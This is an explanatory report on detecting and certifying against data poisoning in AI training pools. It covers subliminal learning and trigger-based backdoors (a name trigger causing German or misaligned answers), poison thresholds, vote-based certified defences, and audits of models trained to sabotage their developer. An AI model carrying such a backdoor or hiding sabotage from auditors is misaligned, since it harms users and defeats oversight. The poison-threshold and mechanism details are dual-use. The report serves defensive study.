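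The last experiment used a small image classifier and 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The researchers tested whether the patch would also make the model misread 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The patch mostly had this effect only after they added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4. In this case, though, an ordinary test would have caught the poison even before they added the clean pictures, because the model already read 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 without the patch.

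### Why clean data can strengthen poison

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Give each training answer a score of 1 if it comes from the German-speaking teacher and 0 if it doesn't. The student explains the score as the sum of two parts, one due to the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one due to the trigger (the name Michael):

score = task + trigger

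Every poisoned example contains both features and has a score of 1. The student can therefore fit the data equally well by blaming the task, the trigger or any mixture of the two. But training favours small changes to the model, and responding strongly to a single name takes a larger change than responding to the whole task. The regression represents this with a penalty, here using the constants that the researchers chose as an illustration:

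penalty = 50 × task² + 1,500 × trigger²

Attributing the whole trait to the trigger carries a penalty of 1,500, while attributing it all to the task carries a penalty of 50. The combination that adds up to 1 with the smallest penalty is about 0.97 for the task and 0.03 for the trigger. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but no number list, so the student shows only 3% of the trait.

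Now add 100,000 clean lists, which contain the task without the trigger and have a score of 0. If the student still attributed 0.97 to the task, it would be wrong by 0.97 on every one of them, and the squared errors would add up to about 94,000. It is now much cheaper to attribute the trait to the trigger. The general formula for the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is:

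L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, while *a* and *c* are the penalties of 50 and 1,500. The remaining term, *q*, measures how closely the clean examples match the task in the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 5,000 poisoned lists give:

no clean lists: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

100,000 matching clean lists: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

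The second figure is close to the 72% in the experiment, but that isn't evidence for the formula, since the constants are only illustrative and L measures the strength of a trait, not the share of answers that show it. The formula's general predictions are a better test. If the clean data are unrelated, *q* is 0 and L stays at 0.03. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. Replacing only half of the lists weakened the effect without removing it. The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison. With 250 poisoned examples, L can never exceed 1/(1 + 6), or 0.14. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, and the German answers began at about 500.

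Other results don't fit the formula. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, though according to the formula no number of poisoned examples should work alone. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

### A shard that passes on its own

If tested separately, a shard of 5,000 poisoned number lists like these would pass, and so would other suppliers' shards of clean lists. The developer could therefore approve every supplier's data and still end up with a compromised model.

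Repeated halving can then lead the developer to blame the wrong supplier. If the first half contains the poisoned shard and the second contains the clean lists, the first half tests negative, and the developer concludes that the fault is in the second. Deleting the clean lists would seem to confirm this, because the German answers would stop. But the poisoned shard would remain, so the backdoor could return as soon as the developer added similar lists from somewhere else.

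A better test would mix each supplier's data with trusted documents of the same kind before training. The developer would need trusted documents for every kind of text in the pool and test questions that contain the trigger. The result would also apply only to the mixture tested, so adding a new supplier's data could make it out of date.

### How far the evidence applies to the pool

Most of these experiments used small models, and Tang and colleagues' smallest had only 160 million parameters. But Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model, so size alone doesn't reliably protect a model. A bigger gap is that all the experiments with language models used fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested homeopathic learning in pretraining, or in larger models with every parameter trained.

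The poisoned share was also high. In most subliminal learning experiments, the biased teacher writes all of the data. Clarke and colleagues note that in earlier work, a trait almost stopped spreading when an unbiased teacher wrote a quarter of the examples. Mixing data from many suppliers should therefore weaken a trait that has no trigger, although it can strengthen one that does.

Even with a trigger, 250 documents in a pool of 9.5 million are probably too few. The smallest number that worked in the German experiment was 500 among 100,000, or 0.5% of the data, which is nearly 200 times the share that 250 documents make up in the larger pool. The researchers found that the minimum was close to one poisoned example per batch on average. Nobody has tested whether that also holds for pretraining, but if it did, an attacker facing batches of 1,000 documents would need about 9,500 poisoned documents,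 or 38 times the threshold of 250.

But a whole supplier could easily provide that many, since each of the 38 remaining suppliers accounts for 2.6% of the pool. When Clarke and colleagues trained models on a single pass through a million number lists, the backdoor worked best when between about 2% and 50% of the lists were poisoned. Varied web text contains far less matching clean data than a million number lists do, so this comparison may exaggerate the danger. Still, a supplier that used a compromised model to write all its documents is a more plausible source of this kind of poison than an attacker who slips in a few hundred.

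### What still helps

If the danger lies in a supplier's data as a whole, the developer can exclude data by origin, as it did when it quarantined the first two suppliers. For the remaining 38, it helps to know which model, if any, wrote each document. With reliable provenance records, a developer fine-tuning a public model could leave out text written by other versions of that model, since transfer is strongest between closely related models.

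The records of which model wrote each text may be incomplete, because a contractor may use a language model without telling the supplier. Even a correct record doesn't show whether that model had a hidden trait. Excluding text from closely related models still leaves the weaker transfer between unrelated models, as well as examples like Bakman and colleagues', whose effect doesn't depend on a teacher with a hidden trait.

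The developer can also compare groups of documents instead of judging each one alone. Tang and colleagues showed that part of the subliminal signal is how often the teacher writes each number. They made artificial lists that matched those frequencies but were otherwise unrelated to the teacher's. In the Pythia models, the artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals did. A developer might detect such a pattern by comparing one supplier's text with similar text from a trusted source, even though no single list looks odd.

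In a second family of models, OLMo, the artificial lists passed on only 5% to 36% as much, so a simple count would miss most of the signal. Harmless differences can also cause false alarms. With 1,000 different numbers to compare, about 50 would fail a test at the usual 5% level by chance, and real suppliers also differ in subject and style. *Knowingly Wrong* describes the same difficulty. A program could tell its two kinds of false-fact data apart by their wording, but nothing in the wording showed which kind was dangerous.

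Comparing examples can be more useful for finding possible triggers. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the name Michael appeared in every poisoned example and in none of the clean ones. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this as a defence. This would be harder if the identifying feature were a topic or a writing style.

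The third option, testing the finished model, is the only one that measures the combined effect of all the data. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They tested their colleagues' usual pre-release checks on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing program identified all three and flagged neither of the others. But these models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Draganov and colleagues report that audits worked less well on models with a backdoor.

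A test can also miss the damage if it uses the wrong questions. Bakman and colleagues' models did about as well as before on general tests of alignment, because the damage was limited to subjects such as privacy. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories. Results also depend on the text around the question. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training data, and 12.9% of the time without it.

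The developer can use this by building tests from the training data. Suppose it lists 20 names, phrases or formats that are unusually common in each supplier's documents, puts each into ten general questions, and asks every question five times. For 38 suppliers, that produces 38,000 answers, few enough for another language model to score. The features don't always have to match the trigger exactly. In Clarke and colleagues' misalignment experiment, an instruction that only resembled the trigger still produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. A developer who asked only 50 questions would probably not notice a difference that small.

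Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, present a method that examines the parameters of a single trained model, so it doesn't depend on guessing the right question. It identified the hidden trait in nearly every student they tested, including traits that didn't show in the images the model helped to generate. Those traits were preferences, such as a favourite animal, and a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger may be harder to find.

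## Training so that missed poison cannot change the answer

Neither searching nor sampling will reveal a trait in a supplier's documents that no inspector can see. Certified training instead addresses whether any remaining poison could change a given prediction. Its proof depends only on how many items an attacker planted, so nobody has to recognise them.

### Limiting the average damage

An early approach put a limit on how much poison could raise a model's average error. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a developer who filters out items too far from the average of their class and trains a simple classifier on the rest. To find the worst possible attack, a program repeatedly picks the item that the current model gets most wrong among those the filter would let through, then adjusts the model to fit it better. This produces a strong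 attack and an upper limit on the damage.

For a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, the ceiling on the error rate was 7%, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. For one that tells dogs from fish, the ceiling was 10%. A classifier of film reviews was much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised its error rate from 12% to 23%.

The filter in those tests used the true average of each class. When it instead used averages calculated from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them, and 30% poison raised the error rate on the digits to 40%.

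The ceiling also depends on assumptions the developer can't meet. Errors on training data and new data must be similar, and the filter must not delete clean items that matter. The mathematics requires a convex loss, meaning an error measure with no false low points where training could get stuck, which rules out neural networks. Calculating the ceiling requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage. The ceiling limits only average error, which a backdoor hardly affects, so it gives little assurance against one.

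### Dividing the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved something about individual predictions instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Use a fixed rule to assign each item to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Put each question to all *k* models and return the most common answer.
4. Settle ties by an order of answers chosen in advance.

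For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by *k* and uses the remainder as the number of the part. Any rule works if it depends only on the item itself, because then an attacker who adds poison can't move a clean item to another part. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the items and fix the random choices.

Data in one part must not affect the models trained on the others. An earlier training recipe rescaled every picture using averages from the whole dataset, which would have let one poisoned picture slightly affect every model, so Levine and Feizi calculated the averages separately for each part. Deduplicating a whole text pool would create a similar problem, since a poisoned document in one part could cause the deletion of a clean near-copy in another.

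The proof follows from counting votes. Say the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. One added item changes one part, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *r* poisoned items, the gap is at least:

n₁ − n₂ − 2r

If this is above zero, the leader still wins. If it is zero, the result depends on the tie rule. The largest *r* that the vote is certain to survive is therefore:

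r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋ if the leader wins ties

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2⌋ if the runner-up wins ties

The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two possible answers, the developer calculates *r* for every rival and uses the lowest.

This argument starts from clean data, but the developer will count votes from models that may have trained on poison. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) proves that the guarantee also holds in reverse. If at most *r* changes separate the poisoned data from the clean data, the clean data would have produced the same winner. Adding a document counts as one change, but altering a genuine document counts as two, because it removes the original and adds a new version, possibly in another part.

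For a backdoor attack, the proof shows that a question containing the trigger gets the answer it would have got without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this stops the backdoor only if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. Zhang and colleagues wanted to prove that adding a small trigger would not change the answer either. They test whether small changes to the input could change each model's answer, and count every model that might fail as a vote the attacker could control. In a test on malware detection, this cut a backdoor's success rate from 66.4% to 1.2%.

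Dividing the data into more parts allows a larger *r* but gives each model less to learn from. When Levine and Feizi divided CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of about 1,000 pictures, the individual models were right 56.4% of the time and the vote 70.2%. For half of the test pictures, the vote was right and would stay right if any nine pictures were added to the training data. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee fell from nine added pictures to five, because the weaker models disagreed more. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, so 1,200 parts of about 50 pictures each still gave 95.9% accuracy, and for half of the test pictures the vote would stay right with 448 added pictures.

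### One model for each supplier

The developer can train 38 models, one on the documents from each supplier left after the quarantine. Suppose 29 models vote that an email is fraudulent and 9 vote that it isn't. A compromised supplier controls at most one of those votes.

| Compromised suppliers | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 29 to 9 | Yes |
| 9 | 20 to 18 | Yes |
| 10 | 19 to 19 | Yes, if ties go to yes |
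| 11 | 18 to 20 | No |

Nine compromised suppliers can't overturn this vote, and neither can ten if ties go to the leader, whether each poisoned one document or all 250,000. Separate models also keep one supplier's clean data from activating another's poison, as happened when Clarke and colleagues mixed the two.

If the developer instead assigns documents to 38 parts by hash, the same vote can withstand only nine or ten poisoned *documents*. Hashing would spread one malicious supplier's documents over all 38 parts, so a few dozen poisoned ones could affect every model.

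Dividing by supplier protects much better against a few thoroughly corrupt suppliers, but it offers less protection against an attacker who reaches many suppliers. Someone who posts comments across the web might get one document into each of 20 suppliers' data and control 20 votes. In the widespread attack imagined earlier, each supplier had a 30% chance of being compromised, so on average about 11 of the 38 would be, enough to overturn a vote of 29 to 9. An insider who can edit the stored data could poison all 38 parts.

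Sampling documents doesn't directly show how many suppliers are compromised, because even if a sample rules out 250 poisoned documents, there could still be one in every supplier's data. To be sure by sampling alone that at most nine suppliers are compromised, the developer would have to rule out ten poisoned documents, which takes a clean random sample of about 2.5 million documents.

Models that are each trained on one supplier's data may also disagree when none of the data is poisoned. A model trained only on medical text will be poor at classifying fraud, and its wrong votes narrow the gap just as malicious ones would.

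### Random samples, overlapping parts and added noise

Bagging, an older method, trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. If 100 of 60,000 pictures are poisoned and each sample contains 100 pictures, about 85% of the samples contain no poison. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) worked out how many poisoned items such a vote can withstand. Their proof concerns the vote over every possible sample, which nobody can compute, so they estimated it by training 1,000 models. The guarantee therefore has a chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1% for the whole test of 10,000 pictures.

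Finite Aggregation, introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), avoids that uncertainty. It divides the data into smaller pieces and uses each piece to train *d* different models. Each model still trains on as much data as before, but there are *d* times as many models.

This helps because some of the models a poisoned item can reach already vote for the runner-up, so the attacker gains nothing by changing them. Suppose ten models share a piece, with six voting for the leader, three for the runner-up and one for something else. Poison in that piece can narrow the gap by at most 2 × 6 + 1 = 13 votes. A developer who didn't look at how those models voted would have to allow for 20.

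The table shows how many test pictures each method classified correctly with a guarantee against the stated number of added items.

| Dataset and poisoned items added | Bagging | Deep Partition Aggregation | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits, 100 | 91.1% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | under 40% | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | under 25% | 34.0% | 37.6% |

Finite Aggregation's result for digits required training 38,400 models, 32 times as many as the 1,200 for Deep Partition Aggregation. Bagging may look slightly worse here than it should, because its guarantee counts an altered item as one change instead of two.

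Other methods use differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Training includes enough random noise that adding or removing one item can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε. In the simplest version, *r* changes can alter a probability by at most e^(rε). If repeated training runs give the leading answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the leader stays ahead as long as:

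r < ln(p₁/p₂) / 2ε

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the prediction withstands up to ten changes. Halving ε would roughly double that number, but it would require more noise, which would make the models less accurate.

The first guarantees of this kind were weak. In a test by Jia and colleagues on pictures of the digits 1 and 7, with 50 poisoned pictures, bagging guaranteed 96.95% accuracy while an earlier privacy-based method guaranteed nothing. The older method also covered only average accuracy. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to single predictions and calculated the effect of several changes more precisely. It reports guarantees on three picture datasets against more than twice as many poisoned items as earlier methods, including bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation.

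### The lethal dose conjecture

There may be a limit to how far any of these methods can improve. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that the limit depends on how hard the task is to learn. They conjecture that if even the most efficient training method needs *n* clean items to get a certain prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned items in a dataset of *N*, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on *N* or *n*.

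The conjecture has been proved for three simplified tasks, but not in general. One task is memorising unrelated facts. Suppose there are 1,000 facts and each training item states one of them at random. A model needs roughly 1,000 items to have a good chance of seeing a particular fact. A dataset of a million items states that fact about 1,000 times, so an attacker who falsifies those 1,000 items leaves nothing to learn it from. This matches N/n, the size of the dataset divided by the number of items the model needs, which is also 1,000. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows what clean data look like and can remove items as well as add them.

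If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation with models that learn efficiently is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The way to tolerate more poison is then to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically altered copies of each picture. At similar accuracy, the vote could withstand about twice as many poisoned items on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs.

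If a task takes at least 50,000 documents to learn, training on the developer's 9.5 million documents could tolerate only about 190 poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Tolerating 250 would require a task that can be learned from about 38,000 documents.

The conjecture implies that a larger dataset can tolerate more poison. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tried, because they trained single models in the ordinary way and the conjecture concerns the best available defence. With voting, a pool ten times as large can be split into ten times as many parts of the same size, so the vote can withstand about ten times as many poisoned documents.

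### Extending the vote to generated text

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the next. If poison changes the third token, a guarantee about the fourth no longer applies, because it assumed the first three were fixed. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by having the models vote on each token before any of them continues, which makes a passage as secure as its least secure token.

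They also distinguish two guarantees: *stability*, which means that poison can't change the text at all, and *validity*, which means that it can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Suppose the 38 supplier models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 20 for "Sorry", 18 for "Unfortunately" and none for "Sure". Two compromised suppliers could change "Sorry" to "Unfortunately", which does no harm. To get "Sure", the attacker has to overtake both of the other words. Twelve compromised suppliers wouldn't be enough, because the closest possible result is 12 votes for "Sure" and 13 for each of the others.

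Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker would need to change to force a chosen answer. It switches votes from the leading answer to the chosen one until the leader is tied with the next most popular answer, then takes votes from both, and so on until the chosen answer wins. Ghitu and Wicker know of no earlier method that gives a formal guarantee against such targeted attacks.

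In their largest test, a model had to choose which of 150 software tools to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a public 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change which tool won the vote. The winning tool was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the public model without fine-tuning. All 500 models took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor, but answering a request on that processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median minimum number of changed examples fell to 163.

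A developer could combine this training with inspection of a fairly small random sample. In a set of 50,000 examples, a perfect inspector would need to read only about 600 at random to rule out 249 or more poisoned ones at 95% confidence. If the attacker altered genuine examples instead of adding new ones, each would count as two changes, and the sample would need to be about 1,200. The guarantee would then cover about half of the requests, and an attacker could still target the rest.

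The results were weaker for open-ended replies. Ghitu and Wicker trained three kinds of model on people's preferences between pairs of replies, using 20 parts each time. Against one poisoned example, ordinary voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of a reply on average. Against nine, it guaranteed the first token in 10–46% of replies, depending on the model, and adding a run-off round raised this range to 42–62%. For 26–55% of prompts, the first token was guaranteed not to be a chosen harmful one. Treating prompts in batches of 100 raised that to at least 92%, but this is the share of a batch that one attacker can't corrupt with the same nine examples, so no particular prompt is guaranteed to be safe.

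Voting also helped against more poison than the proofs cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, voting lowered the attack's success rate in every comparison, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

These guarantees cover only the data used after pretraining. The models in each vote started from the same public model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

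### What it would take to tolerate 249 documents

The vote has to withstand 249 missed documents to complement a certificate with *m* = 250. The table shows what this would mean for pretraining on the 9.5 million documents, at 1,200 tokens per document and 20 tokens per parameter. The last column assumes that all the models agree and that the rival answer wins ties.

| How the developer divides the data | Models | Documents per model | Parameters per model | Most poison the vote can withstand |
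|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By supplier | 38 | 250,000 | 15 million | 18 suppliers |
| By hash | 38 | 250,000 | 15 million | 18 documents |
| By hash | 500 | 19,000 | 1.1 million | 249 documents |
| By hash | 1,000 | 9,500 | 570,000 | 499 documents |

With 500 models, only a unanimous answer would withstand 249 poisoned documents, but with 1,000 models, a vote of 750 to 250 would be enough. Each of the 1,000 models could have only about 570,000 parameters, though, a thousandth of the 570 million that one model trained on all the documents could have. Models that small may manage a simple classification, but they can't write useful text.

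Each of the 38 supplier models would have 1/38 of the parameters and 1/38 of the data, so training all of them would take about 1/38 of the computation needed for one large model. The main drawback is that their answers would be worse. Fine-tuning a public model avoids much of this loss because each supplier model keeps the public model's full size and knowledge, but the developer then has to run many full-size models for every answer.

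The guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time, which makes it too cautious in one respect. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has enough poison to change either of two answers but not both. Neither answer has a guarantee, although at least one will stay right. The difference was small when they measured it on CIFAR-10 with a single poisoned item. Ordinary voting with 50 parts guaranteed 67.9% of the pictures individually and an overall accuracy of 68.8%.

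More seriously, some answers have no useful protection. Two compromised suppliers can overturn a vote of 20 to 18, and an attacker who knows the training method can look for questions with close votes. The developer can't list those questions in advance, but it can calculate *r* each time the models answer and have a person check any answer whose *r* is too low.

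## Choosing what to keep and wording the certificate

Voting limits the harm from undetected poison, but it leaves some answers unprotected and would make a language model pretrained on the pool much weaker. A developer who wants to train one large model in the ordinary way has to decide how much of the pool to trust, and then how to describe the pool honestly to its next users.

### Five options

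The best option depends mostly on how the poison got in.

| Option | Findings that would justify it | Cost in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the 80 known documents | Those 80 fail a hash check and all the others pass, so an intruder altered only those | Almost nothing |
| Set aside both suppliers | The poison arrived in their deliveries, and their records can't narrow down the source | 499,920 documents with no known poison |
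| Keep only documents with a verified origin | An intruder reached the developer's storage, or many documents have no reliable supplier record | 6.5 million more documents, if only 12 of the other 38 suppliers signed lists of hashes |
| Restrict the model to low-stakes uses | Certification would take too much reading, or inspectors can't recognise the poison | Income from all other uses, and the work of enforcing the limit |
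| Rebuild the pool | Random samples keep turning up poison from new suppliers | The price of 10 million new documents, and months of delay |

In the running example, the developer set both suppliers aside because the poison was already in their deliveries and neither could trace it to an account.

Keeping only documents with a verified origin would leave 3 million documents, enough to train a model with about 180 million parameters instead of 570 million. Certification would require a perfect inspector to read about 36,000 documents instead of 113,000, but verified suppliers can still send poisoned documents.

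A restriction on use works only if it still applies when the model is reused. A backdoor may do little harm in a model that sorts support emails for staff to read, but a colleague might later give the same model permission to run commands. Rebuilding the dataset can also fail, because if the poison is on public websites, a new crawl will collect it again unless the developer blocks it.

NSA also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues' results show that this is a poor defence against backdoors.

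### How LAION cleaned its dataset

LAION, a nonprofit organisation, withdrew its LAION-5B dataset in December 2023 after a researcher found links to images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. This was contamination rather than an attack, because the images were already on the web when LAION collected the links, and there is no sign that anyone put them there to influence a model.

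The dataset was a list of 5.85 billion web addresses and captions, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. When LAION first released the list, it warned that harmful content might remain even in a filtered "safe" subset. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had also told a researcher that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024).

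David Thiel (2023) reported the investigation in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a Stanford Internet Observatory report on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The search began with a tip-off, but the links in it produced no matches. Thiel then took the pictures that LAION's own filter had rated most likely to be explicit and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked the matches. A search for similar pictures gave Thiel hundreds of thousands more candidates. The researchers never viewed the abuse images themselves (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

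Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and he had scanned only the images most likely to be abuse material. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what he had found. He could not calculate a proper upper limit because he had not drawn a random sample.

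LAION (2023) took the dataset down "in an abundance of caution". For the new version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) compared hashes of the dataset's pictures and links with lists from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Thiel.

| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---:|---:|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. The matches in the table add up to 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION didn't have to open any pictures because it had calculated their hashes in early 2023 to guard against poisoning attacks, in response to work by Carlini and colleagues.

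LAION also removed about 65 million entries that combined a very high score for explicit content with suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out 176 million. Thiel had feared that a public record of the deleted links would act as a directory of illegal images. These larger cuts solved that problem, because anyone with an old copy can now delete every entry missing from the new list without learning which few of the millions of deleted links were illegal.

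LAION's main claim was that the new version contained no links to suspected abuse images that IWF and C3P knew about as of July 2024. LAION did not claim that every illegal image was gone, and it strongly advised against using the dataset in industry or in finished products.

It went too far once, when it called 2,236 an upper limit on the suspected links in the original dataset and said that this refuted higher estimates. The figure is an upper limit only for images on the lists. The lists don't include images that nobody has reported, and a resized copy of a known image has a different hash, so it wouldn't match.

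Certification was easier for LAION than it would be after a poisoning attack. Child-protection groups had spent years compiling lists of abuse images, but nobody has a list of an attacker's undiscovered documents. Experts can usually recognise an abuse image by sight, while poison may look like ordinary text. An attacker can also test poison against a developer's filters before planting it. Thiel pointed out that people who share abuse images avoid obvious words in captions, but they aren't trying to get the images into a training set.

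LAION's task was harder in one way, because even a single such image is illegal and harms the child in it. LAION therefore could not accept a small number of remaining images, as a certifier could accept 249 poisoned samples.

Cleaning the data also did not change models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel thought most of the harm came from those models, and recommended that people stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

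### Deliberate flaws in Linux

The fullest public record of a deliberate case comes from software. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send flawed changes to the developers of the Linux operating system, to see whether reviewers would notice. The University of Minnesota (2021) said there were only four such changes, one of which was actually valid.

The Linux developers could not be sure of that at first. In April 2021, one of them banned the university from contributing, and the Linux Foundation's advisory board organised a new review of all 435 earlier changes associated with it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the reviewers found 349 correct, 39 in need of fixing and 25 already fixed. Of the other 22, one was removed at its author's request, and the rest either no longer mattered or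 predated the research group. In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Kees Cook (2021), a board member, separates the deliberate flaws from the accidental ones that the review found.

The board had treated the university much as the developer treated its two suppliers, but it missed a visiting student. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) named the student, who had sent four more changes from a private email address. A developer who quarantines a supplier should therefore ask it for a full list of accounts.

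The review took a lot of work. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board thanked 85 developers for helping. Late in the process, LWN counted 42 changes still due for removal, some only because nobody wanted to review code for old, probably unused hardware. The developer also has to decide whether review is worth the work, but on a larger scale. Reading all 500,000 quarantined documents at one a minute would take about 8,300 hours and cost $250,000 at $30 an hour, which could easily be more than the documents are worth.

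### Expected loss and worst case

The developer can choose between the options by expected loss, which weights each possible loss by its probability, or by worst case, which compares only the largest loss under each option. The following example uses invented losses and probabilities to show how the two rules can disagree.

The pool cost $2 million, or $50,000 per supplier, so setting aside two suppliers loses $100,000. Inspecting a random sample of 350,000 documents costs $175,000. A new pool, which the developer assumes would be clean, costs $3 million, including the delay. Training a model with a backdoor costs $10 million.

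The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that no poison remains, a 15% chance that 250 or more poisoned documents remain in the two suppliers' data, and a 5% chance that they remain in the other 38 suppliers' data. If the poison is in the other 38 suppliers' data, the sample has a 95% chance of exposing it, in which case the developer rebuilds. The losses in the table are in millions of dollars and are averaged to include the 5% chance that the sample misses this poison.

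| Choice | No more poison | Poison in the two suppliers' data | Poison in the other 38 | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete only the 80 documents | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Set aside two suppliers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10.10 | 0.60 |
| Set aside two suppliers and sample the rest | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.63 | 0.44 |
| Rebuild the pool | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

Sampling has the lowest expected loss, at $440,000. Under the worst-case rule, the developer would rebuild, because rebuilding costs $3 million and sampling costs $3.63 million if the other suppliers' data contains poison. If the developer could instead set the two suppliers' data aside and restrict the model's uses, it would lose $1.5 million in sales but limit the harm from a backdoor to $1 million. The worst-case loss would then be $2.6 million, so the developer would choose this option under the same rule.

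The expected-loss rule depends on the 5% estimate, which is a judgement. Below about 2.6%, sampling costs more than it saves. Above about 81%, the developer should rebuild without sampling. Sampling is the better choice anywhere between those figures, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate.

The benefit of sampling may also be smaller than the table shows, because the figures depend on inspectors recognising poison as often as they did in testing. If more than about 47% of the possible attacks on the other 38 suppliers used poison that inspectors never recognise, setting aside the two suppliers and doing no sampling would have the lower expected loss.

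The worst-case rule doesn't require the developer to guess probabilities, which is attractive when an attacker is choosing what to do. But its result depends heavily on which outcomes the developer counts as possible. If the new pool could be poisoned too, rebuilding could cost $13 million. Every option could then lead to the $10 million loss, so a developer following the rule would delete only the 80 documents, because that adds the least to the loss.

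Expected loss is therefore the better guide when the developer could absorb the $10 million, provided the developer calculates it using several probabilities. If a backdoor could injure people or bankrupt the company, the developer should first rule out uses that could cause such a loss, then compare the expected losses of the remaining uses.

### A model certificate

Suppose the developer chooses sampling, and the inspectors confirm no poison among the 350,000 documents. The NSA calls filtering training data a "best-effort endeavor" and wants suppliers to describe their methods and give evidence that the methods work. A certificate for the 9.5 million documents could do both as follows.

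| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data covered | Version 3 of the pool: 9.5 million documents, 950 shards, 38 suppliers. SHA-256 hash-tree root: 9f2c…e41b (the real certificate prints all 64 characters). |
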